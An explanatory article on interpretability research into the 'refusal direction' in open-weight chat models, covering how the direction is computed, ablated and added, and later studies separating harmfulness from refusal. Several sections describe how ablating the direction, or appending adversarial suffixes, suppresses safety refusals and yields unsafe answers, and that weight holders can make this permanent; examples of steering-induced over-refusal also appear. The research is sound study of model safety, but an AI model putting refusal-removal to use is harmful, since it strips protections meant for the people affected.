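# The Refusal Direction and Whether Other Safety-Trained Dispositions Are Represented Linearly

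## What it means for a trained disposition to be a direction

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, is a text-predicting program that its developer has trained further to answer people's messages. Some of this further training teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. This is a disposition, a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that in 13 chat models with publicly available weights, removing one direction, which researchers call the refusal direction, from the model's internal activity suppressed refusal, and adding it caused refusal.

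Models learn to refuse from thousands of training examples, and it was not obvious that the result would be as simple as a direction. It is also unclear whether other trained tendencies, such as honesty or flattery of the user, take the same form. Both questions depend on what it means for a disposition to be a direction, and the phrase has several meanings.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes that vector step by step. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

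x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

A transformer keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The value of the stream for one token at one layer is an activation.

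The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A direction in this space is a vector r of length 1, and the dot product r·x, the projection of the activation x onto r, measures how strongly x expresses that direction. Directions are a more natural unit than individual coordinates because rotating every activation, and the matrices that act on them to match, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to have a particular meaning.

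### From base model to chat model

Training begins with next-token prediction alone. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has released all the data and intermediate versions. The models were first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they can handle. The result is a base model, which continues text and may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. A base model may still have seen an assistant's replies during training, since the middle stage here included some instructions and worked reasoning.

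Post-training covers everything after that. For Olmo 3, it has three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning in which a rule-based checker scores the answers.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers supplied by the developer, raising the probability of each answer token by token. A refusal example might pair "How do I get into my neighbour's house while he's away?" with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with breaking into someone's home." A model trained only on refusals could imitate them well by refusing everything, so the loss in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) has two terms, one for refusals of harmful queries and one for ordinary answers to benign queries. A coefficient sets the balance between them. More weight on the refusal term makes the model safer but may make it less useful.

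In preference training, the developer supplies the burglary question with two answers, the refusal and a helpful list of entry points, and marks the refusal as better. In the older method, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people ranked a model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the chat model to produce outputs with a high predicted score. DPO drops the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports trying two sources for the preferred answer, refusals written by people and refusals that the fine-tuned model itself produced under a special system prompt, and choosing the second. Unlike an imitation example, which contains only what to write, a preference pair contrasts two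 answers, and some explanations of the refusal direction depend on that difference.

In practice, developers train refusals in both stages, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Meta trained *Llama 2* (2023) on safe demonstrations first and then with a safety-specific reward model. Olmo 3's recipe, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, includes 10,957 examples from one safety dataset among 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, and 2,203 from the same dataset among 150,000 preference pairs. Most of the change in behaviour came during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time on one benchmark. In the Instruct branch, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and rose slightly by the end of training. Developers also no longer train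 only for flat refusal. The training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity and does not reward the model for refusing as such.

### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, say harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

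v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

r = v / |v|

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation, and ablation removes the activation's component along it:

steering: x → x + αr

ablation: x → x − r(r·x)

For example, suppose the stream has only three dimensions. Two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 0), with mean (3, 2, 1), and two harmless prompts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), with mean (1, 0, 0). The difference between the means is v = (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Dividing v by its length gives r = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

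Suppose a new harmful prompt has activation x = (4, 0, 1). Its projection onto r is r·x = 8/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 3. Ablation subtracts 3r = (2, 2, 1) and leaves (2, −2, 0), whose projection is 0. Steering can raise the projection instead. With α = 3, it changes the harmless activation (1, −1, 0), whose projection is 0, to (3, 1, 1), whose projection is 3. Since |v| is also 3, this adds the whole difference between the two averages.

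Two details of this example matter for real experiments. First, ablation does not change components perpendicular to r, so the dot product of x with (1, −1, 0) is 4 before and after. But it does change the component along every direction that overlaps with r, and the first coordinate drops from 4 to 2. If that coordinate had also carried other information the model needed, the ablation would have damaged it. Second, ablation sets the projection to zero, while the average harmless prompt has a projection of 2/3. In some models and layers, the gap between zero and the harmless average could be large.

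Where the intervention is applied also matters. Arditi and colleagues steered at all token positions but only at the layer the vector came from. They ablated the direction at every layer and every position, because otherwise a later layer could write it back.

Difference-in-means finds whatever separates the two sets, so the choice of sets determines what the direction can represent. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses two kinds of contrast. The first compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. The second pairs two copies of the same harmless instruction, such as a request to explain dark matter, with one copy followed by the opening of a refusal and the other by the opening of a compliant answer. Combining 100 instructions with 100 openings of each kind gave 10,000 pairs that differed only in the response.

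Two other tools recur in this literature. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations, for example "harmful" if w·x + b is above zero and "harmless" if it is below. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, called latents. Researchers use SAEs because of superposition, the idea that a model fits more features into the stream than the stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers turned to the subject of the bridge. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering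 in Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simple linear methods.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to vectors for single words. The vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" is close to "queen" minus "king", so adding that difference to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to neural networks, proposing that features of the input correspond to directions in the network's activations. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial part of the work they classified assumes the hypothesis without testing it.

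The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for example. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one feature, in one model, at one place in the network, over one set of inputs. The way the feature is described can also decide the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. A linear finding about refusal is therefore not, on its own, evidence that flattery is linear too.

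The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish a measurement sense from an intervention sense in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the measurement sense, the log-odds of a concept (French output rather than English, say) are a linear function of the activation, and a probe can recover them. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing any other concept that can vary independently of it. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between the formation of a representation and its use. A network can form a linear representation of something that its later layers never use.

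Park and colleagues prove that the two senses can be made to agree, but only at the last layer and under a special way of measuring angles. Most work on refusal intervenes in the middle of the network, where the proof does not apply. Stretching and skewing the vectors for output words, with a compensating change to the activations, changes the angles between directions but leaves the predictions exactly the same. So a right angle between two directions does not by itself show that they are unrelated. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

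Experiments also show that an intervention can succeed where a measurement fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task when added to the residual stream. Some of them steered the model with over 90% accuracy even though the model's unembedding turned them into incoherent lists of words. A vector that works therefore does not have to decode to a readable answer, although a trained probe might have found information in these vectors that the unembedding missed.

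### Condition, decision and the link between them

A disposition is an if-then tendency, which something can have even when the condition isn't met. A glass in a cupboard is still fragile, and a model that would refuse to help with a burglary has that disposition even while it translates a soup recipe, when its activations need not contain anything about refusal. Training stores the disposition in the weights, the fixed numbers that determine how the layers act. Activations last for one run and can represent only the condition ("this is harmful") or the decision ("I will refuse").

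The statement that the disposition to refuse is linear has three readings. The first is that the condition is linear, meaning that the projection of the model's activations onto some direction tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. The second is that the decision is linear, meaning that the projection onto some direction determines whether the model will refuse. The third is that the link is linear, where the link is the function in the weights that maps the condition to the decision. If h is the projection onto a harmfulness direction and g is the projection onto a refusal direction, a linear link would have the form g = ah + b, and the refusal projection would increase linearly with the harmfulness projection.

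Each can hold without the others. A base model could separate requests about burglary from requests about soup along a clean direction and have no tendency to refuse either. A chat model could have a clean direction for the decision to refuse, while the link leading to that decision was a sharp threshold or depended on who was asking and in what language. Ablating the decision direction would then work very well but would not show when the model refuses, which is what a developer most wants to know about the disposition.

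Comparing harmful and harmless prompts does not separate the first two readings. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, so the difference in means mixes harmfulness with the decision to refuse. The dark-matter contrast is better because it holds the request constant, but the text already contains the first words of the refusal, so the vector may represent a refusal under way instead of a decision to refuse. The best prompts for separating the two readings are those where condition and decision disagree, such as a harmless request that the model refuses anyway (an over-refusal). To test the link between condition and decision, one can run a different experiment that varies the harmfulness projection in small steps and checks whether the log-odds of refusal rise in a straight line or jump.

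### Six tests for a candidate direction

A variable is *decodable* if a linear function of the activations can predict it on prompts that the function was not fitted to. New prompts are essential because, with 256 example prompts and 4,096 activations, some linear function will almost always separate the examples perfectly, however they are labelled. The fitted function, called a probe, may also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, control tasks in which words get random labels. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, and that information may belong to a correlated concept. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is mostly about men, where a probe for French would partly be a probe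 for men.

To test whether a direction is *necessary*, the researcher ablates it and checks whether the behaviour stops. If it does, and ablating a random direction has no similar effect, then the behaviour on those prompts depended on something along that direction. This is causal evidence, which no probe provides. It does not identify what the direction represents, because a model will answer a burglar's request whether it cannot recognise harm or cannot decide to refuse. If the behaviour continues, the direction may still contribute to it, since another part of the network may hold a second copy of the same information.

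*Sufficient* means that steering along the direction produces the behaviour where it would not normally occur. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but a large enough α may get a response from a direction that the model never uses by itself. A push no larger than the natural gap between the two sets of prompts is therefore better evidence that the model uses the direction than a push ten times as large. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists progressively stronger properties that a "linear direction" might have and adds that steering often works when these are only partly satisfied. When Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, they mean these two experimental results, which is a much weaker claim than "if and only if" in logic.

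A direction can pass all of those tests and still affect more than the intended disposition. It is *specific* if the model's other abilities survive the intervention, so that the model still writes fluently, solves the same problems and knows the same facts. Without this check, a fall in refusals might mean only that the model has broken down. The usual danger is contamination. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that a direction taken from a limited set of contrasts may include other factors that happened to occur alongside the intended one. Benchmarks can rule out gross damage only to the abilities they cover.

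A result is *general* if it holds for prompts, languages and settings other than those used to find the direction. Many candidates are weak on this criterion. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes for deception and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. When a probe fails to transfer, it may have learned quirks of its dataset, or the model may have more than one representation of what people call by one name. A success covers only the prompts tried, and Lee and colleagues point out that it does not extend to other models.

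The last test, whether the direction is *unique*, is the hardest to pass, though uniqueness is the easiest property to assume. Difference-in-means returns exactly one vector for each pair of averages, so finding one direction is no evidence that there is only one. Testing uniqueness requires searching for other directions that pass the earlier tests. Some of these may pass only because they overlap with r. In the three-dimensional example, steering along the first axis also raises the projection onto r by two thirds of the amount steered, which could be enough to induce refusal. A separate direction has to keep its effect after that overlap is removed. If a search finds none, the claim that the direction is unique becomes more credible, to a degree that depends on how thorough the search was.

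## The experiment that found a single refusal direction

Before looking for a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues tried circuit analysis, which looks for the individual neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside a layer's attention part) that produce a behaviour. They found the rough outlines of a refusal circuit but learned little from it, as they explain in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview post from April 2024. Later work suggests the search was hard because many heads contribute to refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced which heads write the refusal decision into the residual stream of OLMo-3-7B. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' combined effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. A short list of components therefore could not explain refusal, even if all of them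 wrote along the same direction.

The group then studied features instead of parts of the model. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature in the residual stream, and that this feature causes the model to refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and adding it should cause them. The full paper, which Arditi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, tests both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models.

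### Picking one direction from many

The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: four Qwen models, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama 2 and two Llama 3. Some had preference training and others only supervised fine-tuning. For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate directions, and another 32 of each to choose among them. The harmful instructions came from published collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests.

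The researchers recorded activations only at the last few tokens of each prompt. These tokens are the part of the chat template that marks where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. They are the same in every prompt, so any difference between the activations there must come from the message before them. The researchers computed one mean difference for each combination of layer and template token, which gives 160 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens.

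To compare the candidates, they intervened with each one in turn and looked at the model's prediction for the first token of its answer. They added up the probability of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry", and took the log-odds:

refusal metric = log P(refusal opening) − log P(any other token)

A value above zero means that a refusal is more likely than not. The authors chose the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest value on the harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the metric above zero on harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The candidate also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where ablation might stop the model from writing words like "sorry" without changing its decision to refuse.

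The preview post had used a looser rule, which ranked candidates only by how well ablating them stopped refusals. Adding the top-ranked direction also caused refusals, so the second prediction held in that post even though the rule did not select for that effect.

Choosing a direction by its effect, rather than by how well it separates the two sets of prompts, ensures that the chosen direction plays a part in refusal. But the procedure keeps only the best candidate on a list, even if others would have worked nearly as well, and never tests directions outside the list. The experiment therefore shows that a single direction is enough, but not whether it is the only one. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study what a finite number of experiments can establish about a network, and they call a claim existential when one successful example proves it. The claim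 that some direction controls refusal is existential in this sense. Ruling out other directions would require a search, which Arditi and colleagues did not attempt. They describe their work as an existence proof and say that their way of extracting the direction is probably not the best.

Even so, the experiment could easily have failed. Suppose a model refused fraud requests by expressing one direction, r₁, and weapons requests by expressing another, r₂, at right angles to the first. With equal numbers of each in the training set, the mean difference would point halfway between them:

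r = (r₁ + r₂)/√2

A fraud request with activation a·r₁ has a projection of a/√2 onto the blend r. Ablating r subtracts (a/2)(r₁ + r₂), which leaves half of the original amount along r₁. With k unrelated directions, ablating their blend leaves a fraction 1 − 1/k of the activation along the request's own direction, which is 90% for ten directions. If one ablation stops nearly all refusals across many kinds of request, the model probably does not use ten unrelated directions. It might still use two or three if it refuses only when the projection passes some threshold. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different categories of refusal have different directions, but that these directions act much like a single control.

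### Removing the direction and adding it

The direction is easy to decode. In the preview post, the researchers plotted activations along the axes on which they vary most, and the first axis alone separated harmful from harmless prompts. After a certain layer, that axis was the same as the mean difference. The researchers took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but the axis could equally be tracking harm. They say they use the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and that the direction might represent harm, danger or something with no simple description.

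The main test of whether refusal requires the direction used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a dataset with ten categories that include fraud, malware, harassment and disinformation. None of these overlapped with the prompts used to find the direction. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, which then gave many unsafe answers.

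To test whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers added the vector to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models then refused these too. In an example from the preview post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because this would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

Each answer received two scores. The refusal score depends on whether the answer contains a phrase common in refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It misses refusals that are worded differently and counts gibberish as a non-refusal. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Useless or evasive answers are also safe, so a high safety score does not prove that the model refused, and the classifier makes mistakes. But if an answer contains no refusal phrase and the classifier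 labels it unsafe, the model has very probably complied. In Llama 3 8B, nearly every answer contained a refusal phrase before ablation and almost none did under ablation, while the safety score fell less, so a minority of the answers were neither plain refusals nor harmful.

The safety score can't distinguish a refusal from an ordinary answer to a harmless instruction, because both are safe. The evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal therefore depends on the list of phrases, and that list can miss a lot, as another of the Gemma examples shows. When asked why gamification matters in education, the model with the direction added wrote that gamification is inappropriate there and can be harmful. It was condemning the topic more than refusing to discuss it.

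In the same test, the researchers added the mean difference at its natural length. They had measured that length at one template token but added the vector at every token, including those of the answer, so the total change was larger than the difference a harmful request makes by itself.

The necessity result is both stronger and newer than the sufficiency result. The preview post calls its success at inducing refusal unsurprising and cites earlier work by Zou and colleagues (2023), who raised one model's refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points by adding a harmfulness direction. Earlier attempts to suppress refusal had been less successful. Rimsky and colleagues (2023) steered against refusal and changed a model's multiple-choice answers, but its open-ended answers still contained refusals.

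The refusal direction also tracked refusal in a test that changed only the prompt, without intervening on the activations. Researchers had already found strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. Arditi and colleagues examined one such string in one model and found that it lowered the projection onto the refusal direction.

### Effects on other abilities

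Anyone with a model's weights can make the effect of ablation permanent. Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on models altered this way, including MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). In the largest model of each family, scores on these three tests rose or fell by at most about 1.5 points. Among all the models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score outside the original model's 99% confidence interval.

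The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of the largest models. The test has about 800 questions, so each score has a standard error of between one and two points, and most of these drops could individually be due to chance. The fact that all five scores fell is stronger evidence of a real effect, because if ablation made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 32 times.

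*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* points out that TruthfulQA has categories such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. An unaltered model may get some of these questions right through the same caution that makes it decline other requests. The paper also notes that Yang and colleagues (2023) saw a similar drop after fine-tuning away a model's refusals. Caution is a plausible explanation, but another is that the direction carries information the model uses to answer truthfully. The benchmarks don't show which explanation is right, and the paper lists the limits of its ability tests among its caveats.

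They also measured how well the models predict ordinary text. Ablating the direction did less damage than subtracting the whole vector, probably because most harmless prompts already have a projection close to zero. Ablation therefore changes little, while subtraction pushes the projection well below its normal range.

Later studies have looked for side effects on the topics that models tend to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Ablation left the probability of the correct multiple-choice letter essentially unchanged. When the questions were open-ended, ablation made refusal less likely on the items that the model had mostly refused before. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model answers rather than what it knows.

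Reblitz-Richardson tested how ablating the refusal direction affects moral judgment. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73 in OLMo-3-7B and from 0.75 to 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating comparable random directions in Llama left accuracy at about 0.75. General benchmarks like those Arditi and colleagues used would probably not have revealed Llama's drop. Their direction appears specific to refusal when tested on knowledge, science and mathematics, but the evidence is weaker for abilities related to harm.

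### The Llama 2 system prompt

The result held in five model families and on prompts from a different dataset, but all the prompts were single requests in English. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers often place before the conversation, made a large difference. Llama 2's default system prompt is long and includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

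Arditi and colleagues tested the altered models with and without their default system prompts on another set of harmful instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers about 80% of the time without the prompt and about 23% of the time with it. The rate fell even more steeply in the two larger Llama 2 models. It changed little in the Qwen models, whose default prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant.

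In the Llama 2 models, then, something other than this one direction could still produce refusals. Ablation is supposed to leave the ability to follow instructions intact, so a model that can no longer refuse in its usual way might still refuse by following the instructions in the system prompt. The prompt might also shift the activations along another direction. The preview post describes work by Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that system prompts barely change the separation between harmful and harmless requests, but move activations in a different direction that more directly influences whether the model refuses.

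The chosen vector may also have been a poor estimate for prompts of this kind, and a direction computed with the system prompt in place might have worked better. In that case, each setting could still have a single refusal direction, but the direction found in one setting would not account for all refusals in another.

### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 repeat parts of the experiment on newer models, sometimes with stricter controls. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compares the effect with that of random directions in eight models, including ones from the Qwen3.5, Llama and Phi families. The study inserted words into texts to make the models refuse more often, then shifted the activations at the two tokens just before the answer by 1.5 times each model's average shift. Subtracting this amount undid 41% of the increase in refusals in the Llama model and 92% in Phi and the smallest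 Qwen3.5. Adding it to the original texts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. Halving the shift always changed refusal the same way, but by less. These results suggest that the model's own direction matters, though how much it explains varies widely between models.

He and colleagues applied a stricter statistical standard. Their method accumulates evidence one intervention at a time and accepts a claim only when the data favour it over every alternative by a fixed factor, which is 20 to 1 for an error rate of at most 5%. Both of the original claims, that ablation suppresses refusal and that addition induces it, met this standard in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In two other models, no candidate direction made the model refuse even half of the harmless requests. Adding a single direction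 therefore does not reliably induce refusal in every chat model, at least when the direction is found in this way. Such differences are less surprising given other experiments in the same paper, where language models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training all solved a task almost perfectly, but some needed two attention heads for it and others three.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found a linear refusal direction in the residual stream of all three models they studied: GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in most or all of its layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. This makes it a harder case for the single-direction account, because refusal could in principle be scattered across experts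 with no common direction.

The researchers then tested how much individual experts contribute to the refusal direction. A direction computed from one expert's output had, on average, 78% of the full direction's effect when they chose the best layer and token position for it, and 54% when they used the full direction's layer and position. The experts that the router favoured for harmful prompts did not reliably produce effective directions. In these models, the single direction in the residual stream combines uneven contributions from many components, much as Reblitz-Richardson found for attention heads.

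Marbut and colleagues also tested the Llama 2 system prompt, and the full direction remained effective with it. The prompt's wording alone therefore does not make the method fail in every model. The weaker result in the Llama 2 models may come from how those models respond to the prompt, or from the choice of direction.

The two studies of GPT-OSS 20B used different interventions, which may explain why their results appear to disagree. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose ablation stopped the model's refusals. Ablation sets the projection onto a direction to zero, while Marbut and colleagues subtracted a vector, which can push the projection below zero. They also made the model answer directly, although it normally writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning can change whether it refuses. The mixture-of-experts design is therefore probably not why the ablation failed.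 Reblitz-Richardson's ablation did reduce the refusal rate from 25% to zero in OLMo-3-7B, which has no experts, but this is a weak test because the model rarely refused to begin with.

All of these models have public weights. The experiment requires reading and changing a model's activations, which only the developer can do for a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not extend to the most advanced proprietary models, to larger models or to future ones, and none of the replications here tests a closed frontier model. Neel Nanda, who supervised the original project, later commented under the preview post that it had inspired at least some research inside all of the frontier labs, which suggests the companies are interested but doesn't show that their models refuse in the same way.

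## Whether the direction stands for harm or for refusing

Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts, which the models refused, with harmless prompts, which they answered. The refusal direction they found could therefore represent the harmfulness of a request, the decision to refuse it, or both, and ablation does not show which.

Researchers often assumed that the direction represents harm, and used the projection onto it to measure how harmful a model represents a request to be. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested this assumption on chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compared harmful requests that the models didn't refuse with harmless requests that they did, and measured activations at two positions in the prompt.

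### The end of the request and the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the request with the last template token after it. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request, so the later one has no extra information about what the user wants.

When the researchers left out the template tokens after the request, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2. This suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms only when the model processes those tokens. But the models still refused most of the harmful requests, so the decision can't form only there. The prompts were also unusual for models trained to expect a template, and the test counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as acceptance. For example, when asked for a tutorial on tricking people into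 doing things, Llama 2 without the template tokens wrote about stage magicians, which was neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

The next experiment asked what the activations at each position have in common. Zhao and colleagues computed the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which mean their activation x resembled more, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

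s = cos(x, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(x, mean of answered harmless requests)

The informative cases are the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. The refused requests came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions containing words like "kill" or "strangle". Llama 3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

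At the last token of the request, these mistakes grouped by harm. On average, harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the last template token, the mistakes grouped instead by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this change appeared only in later layers. The researchers also tried neighbouring positions, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in all three models.

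The answered harmless requests included XSTest questions, so the refused harmless requests may have scored as harmless partly because they resemble those questions in style. But style doesn't explain why the refused requests switched groups a few tokens later.

The last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates, also carries information about harm, so the two positions are less cleanly divided than the clusters suggest. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained linear classifiers at that token to recognise ten kinds of harm, such as harassment or hate. The classifiers ranked a prompt from the right category above one from outside it about 94% of the time, and 90% of the time after only the first layer, where the model has probably done little more than detect telltale words.

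### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at the last token of the request. They computed a refusal direction the same way from refused and accepted requests, at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused them and −0.14 when it accepted them.

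Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. At the best layer for each direction, Llama 3 refused 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Such experiments cannot show what either direction represents, because a model will refuse whether steering makes it mistake a request for a dangerous one or pushes it straight into refusing.

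The reply inversion task separates judging a request harmful from refusing it. After a harmful request, the researchers asked the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging the request harmful now favours "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse still favours "No". The harm and refusal directions should therefore push the answer opposite ways, and they did. The table shows the typical responses.

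| Intervention | Harmless request alone | Harmless request with the question | Harmful request with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harmfulness direction | Added: often refuses | Added: "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" |
| Refusal direction | Added: refuses | Added: "No" | Subtracted: "Certainly" |

The "No" after adding the refusal direction is weak evidence by itself, because the model would have said "No" anyway. Subtracting the direction on harmless requests is more informative, because it tended to produce "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made a harmless request look even safer, and the answer should have stayed "No". The result fits better with the idea that the direction controls whether the model replies negatively or affirmatively.

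However, the comparison was slightly uneven, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template. They chose this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they added it to the request alone. That weak effect fits the idea that the decision forms later, but adding the direction to every token also meant that it could act much closer to the answer.

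It is also debatable whether "No" counts as a refusal here. In the comments on *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the forum post that presents the paper, a reader pointed out that a model that says "No" has answered the question, while a true refusal would decline to answer. The authors accepted the distinction and replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that the model learned to use in refusals. They said it is an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. They expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No".

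### One harmfulness direction or several

The same experiments point to several related concepts of harm, although the term "harmfulness direction" suggests only one. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Qwen2's representation of harmfulness therefore seems to vary more by category than its representation of refusal.

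The differences also affected behaviour. The researchers took requests involving hate, harassment or violence and tried to change the model's answer to the harm question from "Certainly" to "No". Subtracting either that category's own direction or the one for adult content worked every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and subtracting the average direction over all categories worked 52% of the time. A single harmfulness direction therefore summarises some categories better than others.

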